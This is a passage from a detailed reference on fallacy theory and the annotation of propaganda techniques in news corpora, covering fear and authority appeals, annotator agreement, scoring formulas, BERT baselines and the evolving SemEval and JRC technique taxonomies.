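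odds after hearing her = odds before × P(she says A, if A is true) / P(she says A, if A is false)

Imagine a resident who thinks the water is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Suppose the first Dr Reyes would call water safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 5% of the time when it is not. If she says the water is safe, the resident's confidence should rise from 50% to 95%. If the second would call safe water safe 95% of the time but unsafe water safe 90% of the time, it should rise to only about 51%. Mizrahi is in effect arguing that most experts are like the second. The formula makes the disagreement about experts easier to state, but a reader can't find an expert's rates in the newspaper.

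### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci think that the trouble affects nearly the whole list of fallacies. They argue that anyone who defines a fallacy faces a dilemma, which they call the "fallacy fork". If the definition is strict and requires the arguer to claim that the conclusion follows with certainty, the argument is plainly bad, but almost nobody argues that way outside textbooks. If the definition is loose enough to match what people say, there are plenty of examples, but many of them are good arguments.

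Their clearest example is the fallacy of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Someone takes a homeopathic pill, feels better three days later and credits the pill. Someone else eats an unfamiliar mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The two arguments have the same form, but the second is sensible because mushrooms are known to contain toxins and homeopathic pills contain almost no active ingredient. The second argument would be weaker if the mushroom eater were prone to airsickness and sitting in a plane that had just taken off.

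Appeal to authority fits the fork. Few people would say that a claim must be true because an expert made it, but many say it is probably true for that reason. Boudry and colleagues regard such deference as often rational, since most of what people know they learned from others. The 2019 definition covers claims presented as true "simply because" an authority said so. An annotator who read it strictly would find little to mark, while one who read it loosely would mark even a patient repeating her doctor's advice.

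They make the same case for attacks on a person's credibility. A lawyer may properly tell a jury that a witness shares an interest with the defendant. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published data that supposedly demonstrated psychic powers, sceptics distrusted his results partly because of his known sympathy for the paranormal. Their suspicion led to a useful inquiry, in which other researchers failed to replicate the results and found serious flaws in his methods.

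Some theorists try to avoid the problem by looking at the conversation instead of the argument's form. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst define a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules of a "critical discussion", in which two parties honestly try to resolve a disagreement. Boudry and colleagues reply that this standard doesn't suit a televised presidential debate, where both candidates are trying to win votes. It suits propaganda even less, because the propagandist isn't trying to settle a disagreement with anyone. Either the rules don't apply to him or his arguments routinely break them.

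Boudry and colleagues add that persuasive bad arguments are seldom explicit. A debater who mentions that an opponent is "on the payroll" of a drug company leaves the audience to draw the conclusion and can later deny having drawn it. This describes the technique of doubt fairly well. People disagree about particular cases partly because the conclusion is unstated and the words themselves may be true and relevant.

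They also think the labels do harm, because a label lets people dismiss an argument without examining it. Philip Johnson, a critic of evolution, accused evolution's defenders of appealing to authority, and people who deny climate change object to an appeal to popularity when someone mentions the consensus of climate scientists. Looking for fallacies can also mislead well-meaning readers. In an extract published by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Boudry says that he mostly found none when he searched real texts, and that students who find none lower their standards until they find some. Annotators asked to mark propaganda techniques are under the same pressure, which is a good reason for the rule in the 2023 guidelines that they leave doubtful passages unmarked.

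### A defence of the labels

Members of the sceptics' movement, who use fallacy names constantly, objected. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing on NeuroLogica Blog (2017), accepted that the fork exists but denied that it makes the labels useless in practice. He also reported that Pigliucci disagreed with Boudry. In answering critics, Boudry quotes Novella's advice to "get out more" and other readers who insist that there is abundant evidence of real fallacies. Both sides argued from experience, and neither had counted fallacies in a fair sample of texts. A count would not settle much, because the number depends on how loosely the counter defines fallacies.

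A better defence is that many bad arguments are exaggerated versions of good ones. In 1995 Walton described fallacies as partly correct arguments that the speaker presses too aggressively, making them seem much stronger than they are. Boudry and colleagues found this unhelpful, since too much of anything is bad by definition. They have a point if the label is supposed to show that an argument is bad. But a label can also help a reader remember which questions to ask, as the Lees' device names did. The label "appeal to authority" is useful if it prompts a pupil to ask what the expert's opinion is based on, even if the argument turns out to be good.

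Boudry's later essay in Persuasion, *The Fallacy Fallacy*, allows for this use. It describes strong and weak arguments as lying on a continuum and quotes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's remark that the listed fallacies are "fallacious except when they are not". A continuum is compatible with a label that opens an inquiry, but less so with a corpus label, because an annotator has to decide whether or not a span is an "appeal to authority".

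### Accurate threats

Appeals to fear have a similar history, except that their defenders mostly work in public health. Health psychologists use "fear appeal" as a neutral term. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) defines fear appeals as persuasive messages that try to arouse fear by emphasising the harm that will come to people who do not follow the message's advice. The threat is often real, as in one message from the research literature that warns readers about tetanus and tells them that vaccination is the most effective way to prevent it.

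Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis combined the results of 127 articles, 9% of them unpublished, with 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none.

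The average effect was modest, at d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The average person who saw the frightening message moved further towards its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Results varied a good deal between studies, but fear appeals did not reliably backfire in any category that Tannenbaum and colleagues examined.

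Frightening messages had a larger effect when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can manage it. The effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of moderately and highly frightening messages, the difference was close to zero (d = −0.05). This suggests that a frightening message gains more from an efficacy statement than from more fear, though the evidence rests partly on comparisons between studies that may differ in other ways.

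*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. The effect was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it did not say whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no significant difference. These results provide limited independent confirmation of the earlier meta-analysis, because Albarracín worked on both and the second reused about half of the first one's samples and added only 15 new comparisons.

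There is less evidence on what people do after seeing a frightening message. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that looked only at behaviour and found a small, statistically insignificant effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Another common kind of study analyses only the messages. AlphaGalileo's *Fear-based messaging in anti-smoking campaigns can drive behavioral change, study finds* announced one such study, in which Ghaleb Rabab'ah and colleagues analysed 27 press releases from an American government anti-smoking campaign. Press releases can show how the campaign used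 fear, but not whether any smoker quit.

Health messages also differ from political ones. About four fifths of the messages in both meta-analyses concerned health, where the danger is to the reader and the reader can act on the advice. On environmental topics, perhaps the closest to politics, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06 in 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 in 13 samples on environmental and social topics. With so few studies, neither figure is much evidence of how well a warning that foreigners will ruin the country works.

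The health research shows that a message can use fear to persuade people without deceiving them. But including advice doesn't distinguish a warning from manipulation, since the 2019 example of an appeal to fear also recommends an action, "stop those refugees". Propagandists have good reason to offer a remedy, because people respond better to threats that come with one.

A leaflet about the water in the two towns might read, "Your tap water can poison your children. Drink bottled water until the council replaces the pipes." If the pipes are lead, this is a responsible public health message with an efficacy statement. If the pipes are sound and the writer sells bottled water, it is a fraud that works by frightening parents. An annotator who follows the 2023 guidelines, which forbid outside knowledge, has to label the leaflet the same way in both cases. Outside knowledge matters even in cruder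 cases. Most readers will immediately reject "they are terrorists" as a description of refugees because of what they know about refugees, not because of the wording.

Annotators therefore often can't tell a legitimate appeal to fear or authority from a manipulative one by its wording alone. If they work only from the text, their labels can record that a passage uses fear or cites an authority, but those labels will also cover honest warnings and good expert advice. To label an appeal as manipulative, they often have to check facts outside the text, such as whether a warning about lead pipes is true.

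## 2019: eighteen techniques marked passage by passage

Before 2019, researchers who trained software to detect propaganda mostly worked with whole articles and labelled each one according to its publisher, an approach called distant supervision. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues' 2017 corpus, for example, had articles from only eight sources, sorted into propaganda, trusted news, hoaxes and satire. *Proppy* (Barron-Cedeno, Jaradat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that scores articles by how propagandistic they are. According to the project page of *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, the system's training corpus had 51,000 articles, with labels based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets.

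Distant supervision takes little annotation work, but it mislabels individual articles. Propagandistic outlets sometimes print objective articles to seem more credible, an observation that Da San Martino and colleagues credit to *Sampling the News Producers* (Horne, Khedr and Adalı, 2018). Outlets known for objectivity also occasionally run pieces that push an editorial agenda.

Software can also learn to recognise an outlet's style instead of its propaganda. Barron-Cedeno and colleagues guarded against this by testing their system only on outlets absent from its training data, which makes the test fairer but doesn't correct the labels. *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Saleh, Baly and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses the same kinds of features to spot extremely one-sided news. It was right on 72.9% of hand-labelled articles and 60.8% of those with distant labels. Noisy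 labels would explain the gap, though the two sets of articles may have differed in other ways.

Da San Martino and colleagues also wanted a system that could explain its decisions. Readers can check a highlighted phrase labeled "name calling" against the text, but they can't do this when an article is classified as propaganda because of where it was published.

One option was to pay members of the public to judge whether each article was propaganda. In preliminary experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that the average annotator could not set aside her own views and was unlikely to label a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if she agreed with it. They give no figures, so the strength of the effect is unclear. Asking annotators to identify specific techniques probably helps, since a Democrat may refuse to call a column propaganda but still admit that "Republican congressweasels"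 is name calling.

The researchers hired a professional annotation company, A Data Pro, partly because crowd workers would have needed a long time to learn eighteen techniques. Their paper calls the annotators experts, but Yu, Da San Martino and Nakov (2019) note in a footnote to *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* that the company had no expertise in propaganda techniques before this work. Its staff were experienced at labelling text and had to learn the techniques from the definitions. They also had political opinions, as anyone does. The instructions told them to distance themselves from the contents, but nobody reported testing whether they did.

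### The articles

The corpus has 451 articles from 48 outlets, about 350,000 words in all. Of these, 372 came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as propagandistic and 79 from other outlets. The choice of articles therefore still depended on outlet ratings, although the labels no longer did.

The published list names 13 propagandistic outlets and the text mentions 36 others, which makes 49 rather than 48, probably because the list has separate entries for remnantnewspaper.com and *The Remnant Magazine*. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* gives 36 propagandistic outlets and 12 others, apparently swapping the two numbers.

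A more serious limitation is that three websites, Freedom Outpost, Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com, supplied 54% of the corpus. Freedom Outpost alone contributed 133 articles. Most of the propagandistic outlets are American sites on the political right. The corpus is good evidence of the writing on those sites, but much weaker evidence about state television, wartime posters or left-wing propaganda.

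### The eighteen techniques

Da San Martino and colleagues drew on Miller, Weston, Jowett and O'Donnell, Wikipedia and others. They included only techniques that occur in news articles and can be recognised from the text alone. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions, with the number of instances of each technique in the final corpus and the average length of those instances in characters.

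| Technique | Definition in brief | Instances | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications, good or bad | 2,547 | 24 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label for something that the audience fears or hates, or else loves | 1,294 | 26 |
| Repetition | Repeating a message so that the audience eventually accepts it | 767 | 17 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger, better, worse or less important than it is | 571 | 45 |
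| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of someone or something | 562 | 123 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Building support by making people anxious about an alternative | 367 | 94 |
| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling to justify an action or idea | 330 | 62 |
| Causal oversimplification | Assuming one cause where there are several, including scapegoating | 233 | 121 |
| Slogans | A brief and striking phrase | 172 | 25 |
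| Appeal to authority | Presenting a claim as true simply because an authority supports it | 169 | 131 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options, or only one, when there are more | 134 | 98 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | A stock phrase that discourages thought, such as "it is what it is" | 95 | 35 |
| Whataboutism | Charging an opponent with hypocrisy without disproving the argument | 76 | 121 |
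| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discrediting an idea by saying that a hated group likes it | 66 | 95 |
| Red herring | Bringing in irrelevant material to divert attention | 48 | 64 |
| Bandwagon | Urging people to do something because everyone else is | 17 | 100 |
| Obfuscation | Deliberately unclear words | 17 | 108 |
| Straw man | Refuting a substitute for what the opponent said | 15 | 79 |

The 2019 list keeps name calling and bandwagon from Miller's seven devices and covers testimonial under appeal to authority. It has no equivalent of plain folks, although readers can easily spot that device in a news report, for example when a candidate is shown pitching hay.

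Da San Martino and colleagues didn't very strictly apply their rule against techniques that take outside information to identify. They left out card stacking for that reason but kept exaggeration, which arguably breaks the rule too, because an annotator has to know how large a thing is before calling a description of it excessive. They also kept causal oversimplification, and their example of it, the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany, is obviously wrong only to someone who knows some history.

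Straw man has the same problem, since an annotator needs to know the opponent's real position. Annotators can recognize the corpus example because the article quotes that position. A writer had advised taking something seriously "but with a large grain of salt", and the article reworded this as "Don't believe it". When an article misrepresents someone without quoting them, an annotator who uses only the text can't check the claim. That may be one reason the annotators found only 15 straw men.

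Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 instances. Doubt accounts for 7.5%, appeal to fear for 4.9% and appeal to authority for 2.3%. The count for repetition is inflated because annotators marked the original phrase as well as each repeat. There are about 35 instances for every 100 sentences, but they are unevenly spread. In the 101 articles set aside for testing, only 24% of sentences contained any technique.

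These shares aren't reliable estimates of how common each technique is in propaganda, or even in articles from these sites, because a few alarming articles are enough to triple the share of appeals to fear. For a competition later in 2019, the same annotators labelled 47 more articles. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task* reports that appeals to fear made up 4% of the instances in the 350 training articles and 12% in the 61 development articles, which teams used to tune their systems.

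The length of a passage affects how well annotators agree on where it starts and ends. Passages of loaded language average 24 characters, roughly three or four words, so two people who notice one will probably mark about the same stretch. Passages of doubt and appeals to authority average more than 120 characters, longer than the average sentence in the corpus (112.5), so annotators have to decide how much of the surrounding argument belongs to the technique.

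### Fear, authority and doubt in the corpus

The published examples are harder to judge than the ones in the definitions. The example of an appeal to fear is a warning of a "dark, impenetrable and irreversible winter of persecution" of Catholics by their own clergy. The passage is plainly meant to frighten, but an annotator needs the rest of the article to identify the alternative the reader is supposed to reject. The example of doubt, "Can the same be said for the Obama Administration?", is an ordinary question on its own, and an annotator can see the insinuation only by knowing what "the same" refers to.

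In the example of appeal to authority, Monsignor Jean-François Lantheaume, a former counsellor at the Vatican's embassy in Washington, confirms that "Viganò said the truth". Viganò was the ambassador there, so Lantheaume may be speaking as a witness to events in his own workplace rather than as an expert lending his prestige to a claim. Walton's question about what an opinion is based on would distinguish the two, but the 2019 definition doesn't include it.

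The annotators' instructions, which *SemEval-2020 Task 11* reproduces, treat deferring to an expert as reasonable as long as the expert is not "the only justification to accept the claim". Their main example has the biologist Richard Dawkins saying that evolution is true, followed by "Therefore, it's true". The passage quoting Lantheaume has no such sentence, so annotators had to infer that the writer was relying on the authority alone to support the claim.

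A passage can be labeled an appeal to fear whether or not its warning is true, as with the leaflet about tap water. Da San Martino and colleagues' conference poster illustrates the technique with the climate activist Greta Thunberg's statement that the world is in the middle of a sixth mass extinction.

### The flowchart

The questions in a flowchart beside the text led the annotators to one of the eighteen techniques, and each technique linked to a page with a longer definition and examples. Da San Martino and colleagues based the first question on a description of propaganda as using "faulty reasoning and/or emotional appeals", which they credit to Miller. The flowchart therefore separates logical fallacies from appeals to emotion.

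Some techniques don't fit clearly on one side of that question. Yu and colleagues list appeal to authority among the techniques that work on the audience's emotions, alongside loaded language and slogans, although logic textbooks treat it as a fault of reasoning. A passage can also belong on both sides. The instructions give "either we go to war or we will perish" as an example of fear and note that it is also a black-and-white fallacy. An annotator who answers the first question with "emotional appeal" reaches the fear label and has to go back to the top to find the other one. The instructions remind annotators that one fragment may contain several techniques, but a flowchart that ends in a single label makes it easy to stop too early.

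The training example was a news story in which Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, criticised his colleagues' behaviour during a speech by President Trump. Annotators were to mark "babies" as name calling, the contrast between obstruction and progress as a black-and-white fallacy, and "stupid and petty" as loaded language. They were to mark "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" as exaggeration and, within it, to mark "killed his grandma" separately as loaded language. For each technique, they were to select the minimal text.

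### How far the annotators agreed

In a pilot, four annotators marked six articles independently. Gamma, which measures agreement on freely chosen spans, was 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 when labels were also counted. Da San Martino and colleagues considered this low, even though gamma is a pessimistic measure, and added the consolidation stage. They divided the corpus between two teams of two annotators and a consolidator, with about 220 articles per team. The work took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article for the three people combined.

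Before consolidation, agreement within the teams was no higher than in the pilot. Each pair of gamma values in the table gives agreement on spans alone, then on spans with labels. The last column gives the share of instances that survived consolidation after only one teammate had marked them.

| Annotator | Gamma with teammate | Gamma with final version | Solitary marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first team) | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 70% |
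| 2 (first team) | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48% |
| 3 (second team) | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 57% |
| 4 (second team) | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 31% |

The higher figures in the third column partly reflect whose marks prevailed in the discussion that produced the final version, which is much closer to annotator 3's work than to annotator 4's. Each annotator took part in that discussion, so some resemblance is inevitable and the figures don't measure reliability. Testing how reproducible the gold labels are would require both teams to consolidate the same articles and compare the results. Da San Martino and colleagues report no such comparison, so the reproducibility of this corpus's gold labels is unknown.

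Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that the annotators disagreed mainly because one of them had missed an instance, and seldom because they labeled the same passage differently. The gamma scores support the point about labels, since taking labels into account lowered agreement by only 0.06 in each team and 0.03 in the pilot. The drop should have been larger if annotators had often labeled the same words differently.

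This evidence is limited, though. When only one annotator marks a passage, there is no second label to compare, so gamma's penalty is the same whether or not labels count. The small drop therefore mostly concerns passages that both annotators marked. A disagreement about which technique a passage uses can also look like two omissions. If one annotator marks the whole refugee sentence as an appeal to fear and the other marks only "terrorists" as name calling, the consolidator may keep both, and each annotator then appears to have missed something.

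The evidence about missed instances is more mixed. Annotators made 11,122 marks that their teammates did not, and consolidation kept 5,921 of them, or 53%. These fit the explanation that the teammate had missed an instance, since the teammate agreed after discussion or at least gave way. Consolidation dropped the other 5,201, so by the team's final judgement the annotator who left the passage blank had been right.

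Omission therefore explains only about half of the marks made by only one annotator. The rest are better described as over-marking, or as a difference in how much evidence each person wanted before applying a label. Annotator 1's solitary marks usually stayed in the final version, yet annotator 1's work as a whole was further from that version than annotator 2's, as one would expect of a cautious person who marks little and is mostly right. Annotator 2 probably marked more freely. Annotator 4 lost more than two thirds of their solitary marks and was furthest from the final version, which suggests a different understanding of the techniques.

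Some marks may have been rejected because annotators disagreed about where a passage began or ended. Da San Martino and colleagues don't say how much two spans had to overlap to count as the same instance. If two annotators marked slightly different stretches of one long passage as doubt, and these were counted as two separate marks, each made by only one person, then choosing one version would mean rejecting the other.

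The 5,921 accepted marks that only one annotator had made equal 79% of the 7,485 gold instances. If an instance is defined the same way in both counts, two people independently found at most about one gold instance in five. Most gold labels would then depend on one person noticing something and two others accepting it.

### Scoring partial overlaps

To compare a system's output with the gold labels, Da San Martino and colleagues adapted a measure from research on plagiarism detection, where the passages also vary greatly in length. Let *s* be a span that the system predicts and *t* a gold span. The credit for the pair is

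C(s, t, h) = (number of characters that s and t share / h) × δ

where δ is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 otherwise, and h is the length of one of the spans. If S is the set of predicted spans and T the set of gold spans, then

P = (1/|S|) × sum of C(s, t, |s|) over all pairs

R = (1/|T|) × sum of C(s, t, |t|) over all pairs

Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of spans, and |s| and |t| are lengths in characters. Precision (P) is the average share of each predicted span that is correct, and recall (R) is the average share of each gold span that the system found. F1 is again their harmonic mean.

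Suppose the refugee sentence now has two gold labels, an appeal to fear on all 40 characters and name calling on the 10 characters of "terrorists". A system marks "they are terrorists" as an appeal to fear and "terrorists" as loaded language. The fear span scores 19/19 and 19/40, as before, and the loaded language span scores zero.

P = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50

R = (0.475 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.24

F1 is about 0.32. If the system had labeled "terrorists" as name calling, precision would be 1, recall about 0.74 and F1 about 0.85. One wrong label on one word lowers the score by more than half, because short spans count as much as long ones. The mistake is also understandable. Da San Martino and colleagues suggest that a future version of δ could treat confusing loaded language with name calling as less serious than confusing it with reductio ad Hitlerum.

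The formula is also lenient about split spans. Dividing by |S| is meant to penalise systems that predict too many spans, but a system that splits the 40-character appeal to fear into two 20-character spans and labels both correctly still gets full marks for precision and recall. Extra spans lower the score only when they go outside the gold span or have the wrong label.

### The first models

Da San Martino and colleagues built their systems on BERT, a language model that Google researchers had trained on large amounts of text. They added a layer that labels each word, or piece of a word, with one of the eighteen techniques or with none, and trained it on 293 articles. Because the layer can't give one word two labels, it could never exactly reproduce the gold version of the refugee sentence.

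The paper's best system for marking passages also predicted whether each sentence contained any technique. It multiplied the word-level scores by a weight based on that prediction, which made it less likely to mark anything in a sentence that seemed to contain none. This raised precision from 21.48 to 24.42, on a scale of 0 to 100, and left recall nearly unchanged at about 21.

| System | F1, spans with labels | F1, spans only |
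|---|---|---|
| BERT with an added layer | 21.39 | 37.90 |
| BERT with the sentence-level weight | 22.58 | 38.98 |

The gain is about one point and may be partly luck, since each figure is an average of three runs and Da San Martino and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. On the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contains any technique, a variant of the same system scored 60.98, against 38.61 for calling every sentence propaganda. In the competition that followed, on the slightly larger corpus, the best team also used BERT and scored 24.88 for spans with labels.

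The system's F1 fell from 38.98 to 22.58 when the score also required the correct technique label. This drop isn't directly comparable with the annotators' smaller fall in gamma, from 0.30 to 0.24, because gamma, unlike this F1, can give partial credit for a span with the wrong label. Da San Martino and colleagues didn't score any annotator with their F1 formula, so we can't tell from the 2019 results how far the first systems fell short of a trained person. Those systems probably couldn't have learned to identify the rare techniques. The competition's training set had only 13 straw men, too few for a system to learn from, and the organisers of the 2020 competition merged several of the rarest labels.

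## 2020-2025: revised lists and overlapping definitions

For the 2020 competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* cut the 18 labels of 2019 to 14, because the rarest gave software too few examples to learn from. It merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, since all three turn attention from the argument to something irrelevant. It merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum because both judge an idea by who likes it. It dropped obfuscation because there was no obvious label to merge it with.

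The merged class of distractions makes sense, but combining bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum is odd. A bandwagon appeal recommends an idea because it is popular, while reductio ad Hitlerum condemns one because hated people like it. A reader who sees only the joint label can't know whether the writer is praising the idea or attacking it. The annotators had already marked the articles with all eighteen labels, so the shorter list changed only what the software had to predict. Later lists restored all eighteen techniques, some under new names.

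In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) added four techniques for a corpus of 950 memes from 26 public Facebook groups. They defined a meme as a photograph with a short text on top. Two of the additions, glittering generalities and transfer, are devices from Miller's 1937 list. The others are smears, which attack someone's reputation, and appeal to strong emotions. Transfer and appeal to strong emotions apply only to images. One example of transfer puts a hammer and sickle, a hated symbol, over two politicians. Miller's cartoon used a revered symbol, Uncle Sam, in much the same way.

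The annotators labelled the text of each meme first and then the whole meme. Adding the picture raised the number of memes labelled as containing a smear from 263 to 602, and the number containing an appeal to fear from 57 to 91. In a meme about the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, the text alone contained loaded language ("hate") and name calling ("terrorist"). The picture showed that Omar was one of the speakers, so the annotators added a smear and reductio ad Hitlerum, since the meme implies that hating Trump is something terrorists do. The 2019 rule that a technique must be recognisable from the text would have excluded many such cases.

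### Six groups and 23 techniques

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted to add automatic detection of techniques to Europe Media Monitor, its system for collecting news. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, set out the guidelines for that work, which the first section of this reference quoted at second hand. Their list has 23 techniques in six groups:

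- **Attack on reputation** targets a person, group or thing instead of the topic.
- **Justification** supports a statement with an appeal, for example to fear or authority.
- **Distraction** draws attention away from the topic.
- **Simplification** makes a problem look simpler than it is, usually by leaving out causes, consequences or choices.
- **Call** urges people to act or think in some way, without an argument.
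- **Manipulative wording** works through emotional, vague or exaggerated language, also without an argument.

Five techniques are new compared with 2019. Questioning the reputation is the 2021 smear technique, renamed. Appeal to values supports an idea by linking it to something the audience respects, such as tradition or fairness, and covers part of what was glittering generalities. Consequential oversimplification is the slippery slope, which claims that one step will lead to a chain of disasters, though the guidelines also include chains that end well. Appeal to time argues that the moment for action has come, as in the guidelines' example from Martin Luther King, "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy". Appeal to hypocrisy came from splitting whataboutism in two.

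Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News in Terms of Genre, Framing*, applied the list to 1,612 articles in six languages. For English they reused the 536 articles of the 2020 corpus and changed its labels slightly. The English articles have 17 marked techniques each on average and the French ones 36, although the English articles are longer. The French articles may really use more techniques, since they come from different years and cover different topics. But their annotators also worked from different instructions, so these averages can't be used to tell which country's press is more manipulative.

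### Two additions in 2025

A 2025 competition on Slavic languages took its texts from parliamentary debates and social media, and its organisers extended the list to 25 techniques. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, their list of definitions, adds false equivalence and appeal to pity, and refers to the website Logically Fallacious for both.

False equivalence treats very different things as equal because they have something in common. The example is that strict limits on alcohol sales boosted the black market, so strict abortion laws will lead to more illegal abortions. This is an argument from analogy, and nothing in the sentence shows that the analogy is bad. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues write in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) that spotting a false equivalence takes "a deep understanding of the underlying issues". That is hard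 to reconcile with the 2023 guidelines they gave their annotators, which forbid outside knowledge. False equivalence arguably needs outside sources as much as card stacking, which the 2019 list left out. False equivalence was also the rarest label in the 2026 corpus, with 74 of 7,412 instances.

Appeal to pity replaces evidence with sympathy or guilt. The example argues that a jury must acquit a defendant because his ten children would otherwise have no parent at home. The organisers put this under distraction. A prosecutor's argument that the jury must convict him because he would otherwise kill again would have the same structure, but it would be an appeal to fear and so fall under justification.

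The table matches the techniques across the lists. The 2021 column includes all 18 techniques from 2019, and the 2025 list includes all 23 from 2023.

| 2020 (14) | 2021 (22) | 2023 (23) and 2025 (25) | Group from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Name calling | Name calling | Attack on reputation |
| Merged with bandwagon | Reductio ad Hitlerum | Guilt by association | Attack on reputation |
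| Doubt | Doubt | Casting doubt | Attack on reputation |
| Part of whataboutism | Part of whataboutism | Appeal to hypocrisy | Attack on reputation |
| – | Smears | Questioning the reputation | Attack on reputation |
| Flag-waving | Flag-waving | Flag-waving | Justification |
| Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority | Justification |
| Merged with reductio ad Hitlerum | Bandwagon | Appeal to popularity | Justification |
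| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Justification |
| – | Glittering generalities | Appeal to values (partial match) | Justification |
| Whataboutism, straw man and red herring, merged | Whataboutism | Whataboutism | Distraction |
| Merged with whataboutism | Straw man | Straw man | Distraction |
| Merged with whataboutism | Red herring | Red herring | Distraction |
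| – | – | Appeal to pity (2025 only) | Distraction |
| Causal oversimplification | Causal oversimplification | Causal oversimplification | Simplification |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Black-and-white fallacy | False dilemma or no choice | Simplification |
| – | – | Consequential oversimplification | Simplification |
| – | – | False equivalence (2025 only) | Simplification |
| Slogans | Slogans | Slogans | Call |
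| Thought-terminating cliché | Thought-terminating cliché | Conversation killer | Call |
| – | – | Appeal to time | Call |
| Loaded language | Loaded language | Loaded language | Manipulative wording |
| Dropped | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Manipulative wording |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Exaggeration or minimisation | Exaggeration or minimisation | Manipulative wording |
| Repetition | Repetition | Repetition | Manipulative wording |
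| – | Transfer (images only) | – | – |
| – | Appeal to strong emotions (images only) | – | – |

### How fear, authority and doubt changed

The 2020 and 2021 lists define these three labels almost exactly as the 2019 list does, and the 2025 list repeats the 2023 definitions, so the only real change came in 2023.

The older definition of an appeal to fear was instilling "anxiety and/or panic in the population towards an alternative". The 2023 definition covers "the repulsion or fear of the audience towards this idea" as well as fear of its alternative. A warning that a vaccine is dangerous now fits directly, whereas an annotator using the older definition first had to treat vaccination as the alternative to something else. The guidelines also require the fear to justify some idea, so words about fear are not enough by themselves. That idea may be implicit, however, which still allows the label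 on many texts. One of the guidelines' Italian examples says only that Covid was just the beginning, and the reader has to supply the idea it supports.

The label has always joined fear with prejudice, and "repulsion" suits prejudice better than fear. It would cover both the leaflet about poisoned tap water, which frightens people without using prejudice, and "You know what those people are like", which relies on prejudice and needn't frighten anyone. A count of "appeals to fear" may therefore include many messages that arouse contempt instead. This is another reason why the health research on frightening messages is an uncertain guide to how well passages with this label persuade.

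The older definition of appeal to authority depended on whether the writer gave other evidence, while the 2023 definition depends on tone. A passage now counts if its tone "capitalises on the weight of an alleged authority", but not if it merely gives a source. An article that quoted Dr Reyes and printed the results from her forty water samples wouldn't count under the older definition, but it could under the newer one if the writer dwelt on her eminence. Tone is harder to point to than missing evidence, so the change probably made the label less predictable.

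All versions of the label cover citations of people who are not real experts. The guidelines state that citing an authority is a fallacy only when the authority is invalid, but that the label covers valid authorities too. Their examples include Richard Dawkins on evolution and Serena Williams on foreign policy. A writer who cites himself as an authority also counts. Annotators therefore don't have to check credentials, but the label doesn't distinguish good expert testimony from celebrity endorsement.

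In 2019, Doubt was defined as "Questioning the credibility of someone or something." In 2023 it became casting doubt on someone's character or personal attributes "instead of using a proper argument related to the topic". This resembles Walton's view that a critic who attacks an expert's trustworthiness should provide some evidence. Read literally, the 2019 definition would cover a well-documented report that a surgeon has botched ten operations, while the 2023 definition should exclude it. But the guidelines also count references to someone's past failures as casting doubt, so the report would still qualify.

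### Overlaps between the new labels

In the guidelines, doubt is an attack on the target's capability and credibility, while questioning the reputation is an attack on its morals and behaviour. The distinction is usable, but both definitions also mention attacks on "character", and some of the examples fit the other technique better. A French example of doubt is the claim that the "pharmaceutical complex" is hiding something about vaccinations, which is a charge of dishonesty. A Russian example of questioning the reputation is the claim that European unity is collapsing, which is a charge of failure.

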